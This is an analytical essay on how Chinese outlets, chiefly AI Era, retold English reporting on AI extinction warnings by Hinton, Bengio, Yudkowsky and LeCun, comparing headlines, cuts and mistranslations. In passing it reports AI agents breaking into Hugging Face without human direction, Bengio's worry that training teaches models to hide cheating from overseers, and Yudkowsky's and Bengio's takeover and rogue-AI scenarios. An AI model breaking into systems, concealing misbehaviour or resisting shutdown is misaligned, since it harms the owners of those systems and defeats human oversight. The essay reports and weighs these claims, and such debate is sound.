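# How the Chinese outlet AI Era reported Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and LeCun on AI risk

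## What AI Era is and how it turns English news into Chinese articles

AI Era (新智元, Xinzhiyuan) is a Chinese AI news outlet, and much of its output retells English-language stories in Chinese. Yang Jing (杨静) founded it in 2015 while working as a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which is affiliated with China's Ministry of Civil Affairs. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, a survey of Chinese AI media by the English-language newsletter ChinaTalk, ranks AI Era among the earliest and most successful Chinese attempts to build a media business around AI. In 2016, AI Era hosted what ChinaTalk calls the first World AI Conference.

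Four scientists and writers are prominent in the English-language debate about extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all humans. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for work on neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI without weighing the effect on the company, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, another of the so-called godfathers of AI, thinks companies racing for dominance may bring extinction closer by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Yann LeCun thinks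 such fears are misplaced. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University, and was previously chief AI scientist at Meta's research group FAIR, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

### Readers, income and platforms

AI Era's main outlet is an Official Account on WeChat, the Tencent app that most Chinese people use for messages and news. Anyone can open an Official Account and send articles to subscribers' feeds, and ministries, newspapers and companies all do so. ChinaTalk compares the arrangement to Substack, the newsletter service. Accounts often restrict comments, so a reader who wonders about a translated quotation may find little context beyond the article.

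ChinaTalk recommends AI Era as a single place to keep up with AI headlines, but notes that it does not do much original reporting. The same guide describes GeekPark as one of the few Chinese technology outlets that consistently produce long original reports. The two AI Era articles that ChinaTalk suggests starting with are a staff test of GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, and a breakdown of the *Nature* paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. That choice suggests readers who follow individual models and are comfortable with some technical detail. ChinaTalk does not give AI Era's subscriber count or explain how it makes money. The 2016 conference suggests that its business extends beyond publishing, but does not show what events, advertising or investors contribute.

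AI Era also posts on Sina, one of China's large news portals, where its profile contains little more than the words "AI Era official account". Sina adds a notice to such posts that the views are the author's, not its own. Articles from many other outlets reach Sina as syndicated copies, often republished under the name of an account that had no part in writing them.

### How a compiled article is made

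A compiled article (编译) is a Chinese article that an editor makes by translating, cutting and rearranging foreign sources. The editor can also add material, and few readers will have the original to compare. Two examples from other outlets illustrate the process. In November 2026 Guancha, a Shanghai news site, compiled a long American television interview with Hinton. The business outlet 36Kr once ran a shortened translation of an essay by Zilan Qian on AI companions, and Qian later listed what the translators had cut. AI Era publishes the same kind of article, but these examples don't show what AI Era itself cuts.

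The work starts with choosing a source. Guancha's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026) uses as its source an episode of *Firing Line*, a talk programme on the American broadcaster PBS, in which Margaret Hoover interviewed Hinton. Guancha's editors said they wanted the long interview because Chinese discussion of Hinton's warnings is fragmentary, coming mostly in news items, excerpts and short video clips. The editors had a reason to say this, since they were introducing their own long article, but they were also a Chinese newsroom describing its own field, and several of the Hinton items from the same autumn fit their description.

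A headline can change the subject even when it quotes the speaker accurately. Guancha's headline on an interview with Hinton translates as "China's understanding of AI is much deeper than the US government's", in quotation marks but without the speaker's name. The interview opens with Hoover asking what ordinary readers of Hinton's forthcoming book should do. Hinton answered that they should demand regulation and take the threat of superintelligence seriously. He called the federal government's proposal to let AI companies regulate themselves absurd, and said that insiders at large technology firms fear superintelligence within a few years, with no known way to control it. Someone who reads only the headline learns of a contest between two countries, but not of Hinton's warning about superintelligence.

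An introductory note (导读) usually follows the headline and briefly summarizes what to look for in the article. Guancha's version, which it labels an editor's note, lists loss of control, machine consciousness, ethics, rivalry between China and the United States, and global governance, so readers who open the article see much of what the headline left out. The note can also replace the author's own opening. Qian's essay began by comparing American officials' questions about children's use of AI companions with a Chinese safety framework's concerns about social order and childbirth. Qian reports in ChinaTalk that 36Kr's translators dropped this opening and wrote their own.

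Most of the cuts are in the body, where they are hardest to see. Guancha promised the "main content" of the interview, so its readers cannot assume that every exchange is there. In Qian's case, the translators removed a section that traced the Chinese government's interest in regulating "AI boyfriends" to the falling birth rate and to the government's past use of the label "leftover women" for unmarried women. They kept a mention of the stigma but, Qian complained, removed who had created it. They also cut a passage on the Chinese app Talkie, which had disappeared from the American App Store and which Qian discussed as a possible security threat. They reduced an account of how such apps sell sexual content to its thesis sentence. The smallest change was to one noun. Qian had written of the market "inside the Great Firewall", China's system of internet censorship, which became "inside the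 Great Wall" in the Chinese text.

Qian attributed the cuts partly to political sensitivity and partly to length, but this is a guess, as the editors have not given their own account. It is also a single case, on a subject that touches Chinese population policy. Hinton's complaints about American companies and Washington give a Chinese editor much less to be nervous about. If politics affects how such material is translated, it may well do so more through what editors promote, as with Guancha's headline, than through what they delete.

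Editors also add their own words. Guancha divided the conversation with subheadings, and the first is a question about what ordinary people should do about the threat of superintelligence. This is close to Hoover's question, and harmless. But subheadings and comments appear among the translated sentences in the same typeface, so a reader can mistake an editor's words for the speaker's.

The last step is crediting sources, which is done loosely. Zhineng Shuniu's (智能枢纽) dramatic article *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (October 2026) drew on an edited interview clip that the science blogger Jon Hernandez had posted. A second account, Turing AI (图灵人工智能), reposted the article with a promise to delete it if it infringed anyone's rights, and a third put that repost on Sina. Sina readers were therefore four steps from the interview: the clip, the article, the repost and the syndicated copy. Someone could drop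 a qualification at any of these steps, and it would not be easy to restore later.

### AI Era's post on Hinton's *Guardian* interview

There is little evidence of how AI Era itself covered the four, only the full text of one short post about Hinton and the headline of a second item, from 2026. No AI Era article from 2023 has turned up, although that was the year Hinton resigned and the signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs.

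AI Era's post *辛顿点名奥特曼马斯克扎克伯格 年底或现AI版切尔诺贝利* (2026) appeared on Sina on the morning of 4 November, a day after the British newspaper *The Guardian* published its interview with Hinton. The headline means "Hinton names Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg; AI version of Chernobyl may appear by year-end". In the first two of the post's three sentences, AI Era reports that Hinton named the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Meta as men who understand the risk and do not care at all, and that an AI Chernobyl will come at the end of this year or next year. In the third, it reports his claim that humans can still keep control and points out that he prefaced it with the word 直觉 ("gut feeling"). The post credits *The Guardian* but gives neither the interview's title nor a link, and it ends with three hashtags, one of which is AI Era's name.

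The post's headline differs from its text in two ways. The text allows for the end of this year or for next year, while the headline keeps only the earlier date. The text also says the accident "will" (会) happen, while the headline says it "may". Both contain the character 或, which can mean either "or" or "perhaps". In the text it joins the two dates, and in the headline it softens the verb. The headline is therefore more urgent about when the accident will happen but less certain that it will happen at all, and a reader in a hurry will probably remember the date.

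AI Era comments on what Hinton said only once, in the remark about "gut feeling". The remark is fair, but it casts doubt only on the reassuring claim. The body of the post includes the Chernobyl forecast without a similar comment, and the post doesn't explain what an AI accident on the scale of the 1986 reactor disaster would be.

This evidence covers only how AI Era handled one interview, on one morning, in its briefest format. The three-sentence post has no introductory note or long translated passages, so it cannot show how AI Era edits a full WeChat article. It also cannot show how often the outlet picks the most alarming line, or whether its treatment of Hinton has changed since 2023.

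### Which headline habits belong to the trade

AI Era's closest rivals are QbitAI (量子位) and Synced (机器之心). ChinaTalk describes QbitAI as accessible, inclined to follow popular trends and widely read in China's AI community. It describes Synced, also founded in 2015, as much closer to machine learning research than more general technology outlets are. By that description, QbitAI competes with AI Era for casual readers, while Synced has less need for startling headlines. ChinaTalk compares the outlets' content but not their headlines, so other Chinese outlets' coverage of Hinton in the same weeks is better evidence for comparing headlines.

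The nearest match is Huxiu's (虎嗅) *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), which covers the same *Guardian* interview. Huxiu, a business and technology site, used the warning that AI may tear the whole of society apart in its headline, and opened with a 78-year-old scientist who has begun to doubt where his life's work is taking humanity. AI Era had led with three famous names and a date, and its headline also kept a "may". Each outlet took one striking line from a long conversation, and Huxiu's readers came away thinking that Hinton fears a divided society, while AI Era's readers thought he fears an accident and the men to blame for it.

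Some headlines had no reporting verb. The headline of Kuai Keji's (快科技) *AI教父辛顿：AI已经具备意识 人类若不友好相处就完了* (2026) gives Hinton's name and a colon, then states that AI already has consciousness and that humans are finished if they do not get along with it. The text, which relays an interview in *The Daily Telegraph*, says that Hinton "insists" on this, which signals that the point is in dispute. The colon only attributes the claim to Hinton, and readers who trust a Nobel laureate may take it as a finding.

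Zhineng Shuniu went furthest. In its headline, it said Hinton had "despairingly" changed his tune, called on readers to give up control, and presented a superintelligent AI that acts as a mother as humanity's only way out. But the article opens with a conditional claim, that humans are finished *if* such a system comes to care more for itself than for protecting them. Hinton had also proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" in August 2025, as Fortune (2026) noted, more than a year before Zhineng Shuniu presented his change of tune as news.

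This kind of excitement also appears in stories that aren't about danger. ChinaTalk describes one popular WeChat account, Cyber Zen Heart, as mixing news with articles that bait readers with how awesome a new product is. Huxiu and Kuai Keji use "AI godfather" in their headlines, but Chinese editors didn't invent the label. The headlines of DW and Quiroz-Gutierrez's article also use "godfather". AI Era's headline omits the label and uses only Hinton's surname, presumably because its readers already know who he is.

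21st Century Business Herald's (21世纪经济报道) *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026) used the same one-paragraph format with more restraint than AI Era. It reported that Hinton had publicly answered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Its headline covers only the quarrel and Hinton's point that people who believe AI threatens humanity are irresponsible if they stay silent. The paragraph gives Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, along with Huang's objections that the figure has no basis in research and that constant talk of catastrophe frightens the public and holds back useful applications. It names its reporter but does not identify the interview it quotes, which AI Era's post does. However, AI Era's paragraph includes no reply from the three men whom Hinton accuses of not caring.

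## Hinton's departure from Google and his later warnings

Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May 2023, through an interview with Cade Metz of *The New York Times*. Hinton was 75 and a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, and he had worked at Google for more than ten years. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he was leaving partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence.

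### What Hinton said in May 2023

Hinton told Metz that part of him now regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He also said it was hard to see how to keep bad actors from using the technology for bad things.

The Taiwanese technology site TechNews quoted Hinton as saying that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He saw lost jobs and a flood of false information as the nearer dangers. According to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2023), he thought competition made both worse because the big companies were releasing AI at a dangerous speed. He saw extinction as a more distant danger. Before he left Google, an interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he said it was not inconceivable.

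Hinton corrected the newspaper on Twitter the same day. He wrote that Metz had implied he left in order to criticise Google, when in fact he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had "acted very responsibly", which DW included in its report the next day. Without the correction, Hinton looks like a whistleblower with a grievance against his employer, but his complaint was about the technology and the race to release it.

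### The regret in translation

AI Era's report of the resignation has not been found, so its headline, its wording of Hinton's regret and its handling of the correction are unknown. Other newsrooms' reports from that week show how easily an outlet could leave out the qualifier that only "a part of him" felt regret.

Some of the English coverage had already dropped the word "part". The headline of Prakash's *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (2023), in *Fortune*, has Hinton saying he "regrets his life's work because it can be hard to stop" bad actors. The word "because" joins two remarks that Hinton had made separately. The article went online on the afternoon of 1 May, New York time. A Chinese editor who translated the headline accurately would still have reported an unqualified regret and a reason for it.

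In Hong Kong, unwire.hk put the phrase 後悔投身 AI 行業, "regret going into the AI industry", in quotation marks, which turned Hinton's mixed feelings about what he had made into regret over his choice of career. TechNews was closer with 有點遺憾, "a little regretful". The noun 遺憾 is also milder than 後悔, since people can feel it about something they would do again. But TechNews was more specific than Hinton in linking the regret to lost jobs and false information.

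Both sites reproduced Hinton's tweet in English. TechNews also translated it, but left out the first sentence, in which he objects to Metz's account. Readers who didn't know English would have learned why Hinton left, but not that he was correcting a newspaper. Both outlets write for readers outside mainland China, so their choices are weak evidence of how an editor in Beijing would have handled the same material.

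### The 10 to 20 percent estimate

In the year he resigned, Hinton gave his first estimate of the danger, about a 10% chance of AI having catastrophic consequences for humanity, according to Zimubang's (字母榜) *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal ifeng. A year later, the BBC's *Today* programme asked whether he had changed his mind. Hinton said not really, and gave a figure of 10 to 20%. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor, pointed out that the figure was going up, and Hinton agreed that if it moved at all, it would be upwards.

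In September 2026, Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that the chance of extinction within ten years was more than 10%, and that putting it at 1% was silly and rash. In October, he told *The Guardian* that the chance was 10 to 20% over the next few decades.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the first was for catastrophic consequences, which need not mean that everyone dies, and the later ones cover different periods. A 10% chance within ten years is considerably more alarming than the same chance spread over several decades. Zimubang's text includes the periods, but its headline, which translates as "Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang: the probability of AI wiping out humanity is 10% to 20%", omits them. *21st Century Business Herald*, reporting the same quarrel, gave only the 10% figure.

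Hinton largely accepted Huang's objection that the number had no basis in research. He replied that he was trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not making a prediction. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. He said no one can assess the risk scientifically because humanity has never been in this situation. Everyone therefore relies on intuition, he said, and people's intuitions tend to agree with their financial interests.

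That is a fair answer to Huang, who had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at zero, since zero has no better scientific basis than 10%. It gives less support to Hinton's own figure. If the numbers are all intuitions, it is hard to see why 1% is silly and 10% is sensible, and the remark about financial interests concerns why people believe something, not whether they are right. Hinton offered the figure to say that the risk is serious, but Zimubang's headline used the verb "is", which presented the figure as a measurement.

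Zimubang also added support for Hinton's views, but it is weaker than it looks. Straight after them, it reported that a *Lancet* commission of 35 experts had placed malicious use of AI, along with nuclear conflict, at the top of its threats to human health up to 2100, though it mentioned that the commission thought these events unlikely. But malicious use means people doing harm with AI, while Hinton had been talking about AI taking over. The article's last line is looser still, because it has Hinton saying that the time left to us is a few decades. He had said that people have only a few years to get used to no longer being the only intelligent beings.

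### From warnings to a proposal

Hinton spoke in Shanghai in July 2025. An AI Era article on the speech would have been a good test of whether the outlet frames him differently when he is a guest in China, but none has turned up either.

Huxiu did compare the Hinton of 2023 with the Hinton of 2026, in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an article compiled from a 55-minute interview on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. Its writer thought Hinton had become noticeably more specific since he left Google, and the writer's example supports this. Hinton now wants governments to treat the most advanced AI models like new medicines. A company would have to gather evidence that its model is safe, submit it to independent evaluation and satisfy a regulator before release, as drug companies do with the US Food and Drug Administration. At present, companies mostly test their own models, release them and fix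 what goes wrong.

The proposal addresses Hinton's 2023 complaint that competition was making companies release AI too fast. He does not want to stop development. He told the podcast's host, Nayeema Raza, that AI is too useful in science, medicine and education to stop, and that too much money is behind it. He uses it himself. He had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with OpenAI's GPT, which took minutes to design and run experiments that would once have taken a week. He had also just briefed American senators privately and came away slightly more hopeful, though he noted that the senators who attend such meetings are the ones who are already worried.

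Huxiu's headline on this fairly constructive conversation translates as "'AI godfather' Hinton's latest warning: humanity may have only one or two years left to prepare". In the article, this is the time left for regulation, safety testing and social adjustment, and the estimate depends on models continuing to improve quickly and starting to help build their successors. A hurried reader could easily think it meant the time left before disaster. Less than four weeks later, AI Era gave its own deadline, the end of the year.

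### The "AI Chernobyl" of November 2026

AI Era's post of 4 November on Hinton's *Guardian* interview seems more accurate when compared with Hinton's words than when compared with the other Chinese reports. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, quotes the sentence that AI Era condensed: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Hinton did not attach a condition or say "may". The body of AI Era's post is therefore an accurate translation, since it gives both dates and uses "will". The headline is less faithful because it uses "may", which is weaker than what Hinton said, and gives only the year-end date.

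AI Era left out the rest of Hinton's sentence, in which he says that such an event may be enough to make people really pay attention. He also said that the world could recover from it and that it would make leaders other than Donald Trump take notice. Hinton was describing a shock that might frighten governments into acting while there is still time, but AI Era's readers weren't told why he might see some use in it.

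They also had to guess what an AI Chernobyl would be. Hinton had in mind an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that causes a massive brownout, or one that brings down the financial system. Kuai Keji explained this to its readers that evening, and added that the attack would be the work of hackers using AI, not an AI rebellion as in science-fiction films. That clarification is useful but perhaps too simple, because Hinton, according to Landymore, thinks AI systems might carry out such an attack on their own or under the direction of criminals. He had also compared the coming accident with one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside hacker was directing them. Hinton called the break-in the industry's Three Mile Island, after the partial meltdown at an American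 nuclear plant in 1979.

The most cautious version came from The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news site. In *"AI教父"辛顿：AI可能在今明两年引发大规模风险事件* (2026), the reporter Yu Yan wrote that AI may cause a large-scale event this year or next *if no effective measures are taken*, for example by temporarily paralysing the financial or power system. Yu attributes this version to remarks that Hinton made on 3 November before the screening of a documentary about AI. Either Hinton put it more carefully there or Yu softened it in summary. Further down, Yu also quotes the Chernobyl sentence from *The Guardian*, without a condition. AI Era did not cut a condition, because the sentence it was translating had none.

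The outlets differ more on Hinton's accusation against the three company heads. In The Paper's translation, Hinton thinks Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but do not care, and would rather have the money. AI Era kept the charge that they do not care but left out the motive. Kuai Keji softened the accusation, reporting that the men know the dangers but, under commercial pressure, have not given them enough attention. AI Era's version is harsher and, on this point, closer to what Hinton said.

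This also differs from May 2023, when Hinton posted on Twitter within hours so that nobody would think he was attacking Google. Zimubang reported that by October 2026 he was telling *The Guardian* that Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel see themselves as supermen who ought to run society. By leading with names, AI Era reflected a new element of Hinton's warnings, and the names probably attract readers too.

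The Chinese headlines were less alarming than the English ones. All four Chinese outlets included "may" or "possibly" in the headline, while neither of the two English-language headlines did. IT Home's (IT之家) *"AI教父"辛顿：今明两年就有可能发生人工智能领域的切尔诺贝利事故* (2026) appeared on Sina on the afternoon of 4 November, and Kuai Keji's report, with very similar wording, followed on ifeng about half an hour later. One of the English-language headlines was Kennedy's *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026), which drew on Hinton's comments to Britain's Channel 4 News later that month.

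| Report | Date in the headline | Certainty in the headline | Name for the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Era | By year-end | May appear | AI version of Chernobyl |
| The Paper | This year or next | May cause | Large-scale risk event |
| IT Home | This year or next | May happen | Chernobyl accident in AI |
| Kuai Keji | This year or next | May happen | Chernobyl-grade accident |
| Landymore | None | "Get ready" | Chernobyl-style "blackout" |
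| Kennedy | None | "Is coming" | AI "Chernobyl" |

Of the four Chinese outlets, only AI Era shortened the date, which is the clearest distortion in its post. The Paper was the only one to avoid the word "Chernobyl" in its headline.

The Paper's full-length report also included much that was missing from AI Era's three sentences. Hinton told *The Guardian* that he is not a "doomer", an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks AI will probably end in catastrophe. He said AI could still bring a wonderful future, and he expects to find out within ten years whether people can manage the risks. He supports compulsory tests of the most advanced models, independent evaluation and common standards between governments, and he would consider a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. He told the documentary's makers that he feels a responsibility to use his reputation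 for this cause, even if he uses it all up.

AI Era does not deserve the blame for all of these gaps. Sina files the post as a video, so the three sentences were probably a caption, and the video may have explained the brownout or mentioned the tests. But many people scrolling through a feed read only the caption, and they saw only the claims that three famous men do not care and that a disaster is due.

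AI Era reported that Hinton's belief that humans can still keep control rests on a "gut feeling", a detail that The Paper and Kuai Keji both omitted. Three weeks earlier, Zimubang had used the same Chinese word in reporting Hinton's view that everyone who estimates the danger is going by intuition. That applies to his own estimate of 10 to 20%, and presumably to the forecast of a Chernobyl by the end of next year.

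## Yudkowsky's and Bengio's calls to stop or slow AI, and LeCun's replies

Hinton wants governments to test advanced AI, not to stop it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the pause letter, whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought they were asking for too little, while Yann LeCun rejected the idea of a pause.

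### Yudkowsky's case for a shutdown

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in TIME on 29 March 2023. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed. But they were worried about AI that could compete with humans, while he thought the real issue was what happens once AI is smarter than humans. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least 30 years.

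Yudkowsky based his prediction that everyone will die on the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care about human beings. He argued that present methods will most likely produce one that pursues other goals and treats people as raw material, even if it does not hate them. It would think far faster than its opponents, and he compared the contest to the 11th century fighting the 21st. It could also act outside computers by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that they could not learn from the first serious failure of such an AI because it would kill them.

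The weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument is his claim about the goals an AI would have. If a vastly more capable system had goals that conflicted with human survival, it is hard to see how people would win. It is much less clear whether training produces such goals by default, and most of his critics focus on this point.

Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide, indefinite halt, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy the data centre with an airstrike. He thought they should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should even accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

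Yudkowsky was asking states to enforce an international agreement, not calling for private violence. An editor who kept the airstrike and cut the agreement would badly misrepresent him. His demand also depends on his near-certainty that AI would otherwise kill everyone, since even a terrible war may be the lesser evil in that case. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, as Hinton has, would find it much harder to justify risking nuclear war.

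In September 2025 Yudkowsky made the case in a book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own that bring them into conflict with people, and it describes one way extinction could happen and what it would take to survive. According to *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025), the book's thesis is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The title was deliberately blunt. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have long avoided sounding alarmist and that somebody has to say what is happening. A Chinese headline that led with everybody's death would therefore follow Yudkowsky and Soares's own choice, and a compiled article should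 be judged by whether it goes on to give their reasoning.

### Bengio's more conditional warning

Bengio supported the pause but didn't join Yudkowsky's call for a total shutdown. In May 2023 he published an essay, "How Rogue AIs may Arise". According to jai, who wrote a video script about the Turing Award winners' disagreement, Bengio used "rogue AI" to mean an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity.

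Bengio began from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would then overtake people, because it can copy itself, share what it learns and draw on far more memory. If it also acted on its own and had goals that did not strictly include human wellbeing, it could go rogue. Somebody might build such a system on purpose, or it could arise by accident if its makers specified a goal badly or if it came to value staying switched on as a means to another goal.

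Bengio qualified each step of his argument with an "if" or a "could", which is the main difference from Yudkowsky. His remedy was also narrower. He thought a ban on giving autonomy to the most powerful systems would be a good start, and he saw promise in AI that answers questions without acting in the world.

Bengio and Yudkowsky both still signed a one-sentence statement from researchers and executives at the end of May 2023. It declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350, among them Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, which is presumably why the heads of AI companies could sign it alongside Yudkowsky, who wanted to close their data centres.

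In a blog post on 11 September 2026, Bengio wrote that AI systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to cause serious harm, and that recent incidents showed them planning over days or weeks. Dong Jing (2026), in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, reported the post for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Bengio also suspected that companies' attempts to correct misalignment (AI behaviour that its makers did not intend) may only be hiding it.

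Trainers penalise a model when they catch it cheating, but a model that cheats undetected keeps its reward. Bengio suggested that repeated training may therefore favour concealment as well as honesty, and a fall in detected cheating would not show which had increased. He asked for more research on monitoring AI systems' actions, written reasoning and internal network activity. This request makes sense even to someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

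### LeCun's objections

LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticized the pause within days. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun argued that governments should regulate products but not research. He didn't expect language models to reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger, because they learn from text and have little grasp of the physical world. He compared asking how to make superhuman AI safe to asking how to make a jet engine safe before anyone had invented one.

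He developed this in Toronto in June 2023, at a public debate on whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). LeCun said intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He said engineers would give future systems objectives and guardrails, and would improve both by trial and error, as they had with aircraft. Mitchell thought talk of extinction distracted from harms that AI was already causing.

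Bengio and Tegmark only had to show that the threat was real, not that disaster was likely. They could point out that nobody yet knew how to write objectives that a much smarter system would follow as intended, and that a careless or malicious developer could leave out the guardrails. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

LeCun's comparison with aircraft works if the early failures are small enough to learn from, which Yudkowsky denies. LeCun's point about the limits of language models is less convincing now, because the systems he thought too weak to worry about were breaking into other companies' computers by the summer of 2026. But the break-ins do not show whether better engineering can prevent future ones.

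That autumn the argument moved to social media and focused more on motives. On Facebook, LeCun asked experts who did not believe in extinction threats to speak up, and Bengio argued with him in the comments, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*. On X, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", DailyAI reported. He feared that they would frighten regulators into restricting open research and leave a few companies in control of AI.

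In an interview, Ng similarly accused big technology companies of promoting the fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Hinton replied that his departure from Google did not fit this theory, since he had left so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun sided with Ng. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping those who wanted to restrict access to AI research.

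Hinton's answer is good evidence about his own motives, but not about whether the companies were using a sincere warning for their own ends. LeCun's word "inadvertently" allowed for Hinton's sincerity. LeCun had an interest of his own, since he worked for Meta, which was releasing its models openly and had much to lose from restrictions. None of this shows whether AI might kill everyone, because a self-interested lobbyist can be right about a danger.

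English-language reporters had already presented the exchange as a fight before any Chinese editor could. The headline of Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) announces the quarrel, although it also includes Ng's charge. VentureBeat sorted the four men into two camps and contrasted this split with their earlier united front. When the dispute flared up again in November, Marcus's *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* described the participants as "at each other's throats", but it also identified real questions about whether deep learning understands anything and how governments should regulate AI.

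LeCun has not softened his view of AI risk. In 2023 he called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). In October 2026 the Chinese technology site IT Home reported that he had dismissed claims that AI will cause extinction as 脱离现实, "divorced from reality", and considered AI consciousness an illusion. IT Home put his view at the end of an article on Hinton, under a reminder that not every "AI godfather" is so pessimistic, and gave it only two sentences, with none of his reasons.

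### AI Era's "10%" headline

No AI Era articles from 2023 were available, so how the outlet handled the TIME article, the pause letter and the disputes with LeCun is unknown. No AI Era report on the 2025 book has been found either, and it is unclear how the outlet handled Bengio's 2026 blog post. The best evidence of how it covers an extinction warning at full length is its article of 10 September 2026, which Wallstreetcn syndicated.

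The headline of AI Era's *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认* (2026) translates as "Over 100 million views! Anthropic's alignment lead personally admits: probability of AI exterminating humanity within ten years exceeds 10%". The story began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that staff really did believe AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

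The headline therefore gets the man, number and period right. By contrast, JRJ's (金融界) *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), republished from another site, wrongly attributed the figure to Coxon and described him as a leading safety researcher, which he was not.

The 100 million views belonged to Coxon's resignation post, as AI Era's own text makes clear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also attributes the huge audience to that post. But the number appears directly before Hubinger's name, so it seems to describe his statement. The verb 亲认 ("personally admits") also makes his opinion sound like a fact he had been withholding. In the body, AI Era first quotes Hubinger with the words "I personally", then states in its own voice that the probability "already exceeds 10%" and that humanity is in danger.

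The most serious error is a mistranslation. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. AI Era translated this as "clearly not on the right track" (明显不在通向解决方案的正轨上), which turns Hubinger's doubt about the company's progress into a claim that it is failing. Earlier in the article, AI Era had summarised the same sentence even more loosely, saying that Anthropic had no plan "at all" and that its research route had "clearly gone off course".

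The English phrase was not especially hard to translate. Zimubang translated it correctly, writing that Hubinger could not see that Anthropic was clearly on track. TMTPost's (钛媒体) *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年"灭绝人类"概率超10%* (2026) is close enough, reporting no clear sign of the company moving towards a solution.

AI Era also attributed a line of its own to Hubinger. After the words "he admits" and a colon, the article says that we have built a monster and do not even have a rope in our hands. Neither image appears in the reply that Axios quotes. The line has no quotation marks, but it comes just after a genuine quotation, so a reader could easily take it for another.

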